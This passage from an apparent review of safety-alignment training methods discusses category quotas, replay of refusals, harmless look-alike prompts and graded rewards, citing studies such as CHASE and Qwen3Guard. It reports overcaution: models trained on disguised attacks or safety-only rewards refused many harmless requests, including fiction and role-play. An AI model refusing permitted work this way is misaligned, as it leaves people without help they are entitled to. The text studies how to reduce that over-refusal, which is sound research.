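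Quotas also depend on the category list. A broad category such as weapons can keep its share of the data while losing every request about one kind of weapon. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) avoids fixed categories. It identifies patterns in a model's internal activity that appear more often on safety data than on general text, then picks examples that together cover as many of these patterns as possible. This could preserve variety within a category, but only variety that the model already represents.

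Replay mixes easy requests back in after training has concentrated on hard ones. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama model on about 800 plain harmful requests that it already refused and 800 disguised ones that it answered. The paper reports almost no learning signal on either set, because the model's responses to each request were nearly all refusals or nearly all answers. Some signal should have remained on the plain requests, since their reward also ranked refusals by quality. GRPO still raised refusals of the disguised requests from 0% to 48%.

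They then fine-tuned the model on its best refusals of the disguised requests, its own earlier refusals of the plain ones, and helpful answers to ordinary questions. Replaying the earlier refusals meant nobody had to write new ones. The final model refused none of 100 ordinary questions, but its score on a chat benchmark fell from 7.42 to 5.50, and it refused more harmless requests that involved fiction or role-play. Their ablation compared sources of attacks, so it can't show how much the replay contributed.

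Training on replayed refusals makes a model more likely to refuse, so the mix also needs harmless requests. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, training on disguised attacks alone raised the 8B model's refusals of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. Adding an equal number of harmless look-alikes lowered this to between 14% and 17%, but also let more attacks succeed. The team filtered the look-alikes by difficulty too, keeping only those that the model answered at least once in four attempts. This removed about 9% of them, including those the model was most likely to refuse by mistake.

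Changing the reward can have a similar effect. When Qwen3Guard rewarded safety alone, the refusal rate on its test set reached 95% to 97%. When it also penalised refusals and rewarded helpfulness, the refusal rate was 5% to 6%, and WildGuard still rated at least 97% of the responses safe. A graded reward like this also distinguishes between eight safe responses, so easy requests can again contribute to training. But they would mostly teach the model which safe response is more helpful, and a developer who wants the model to keep reliably refusing plain weapons requests would still need to include those requests in training.
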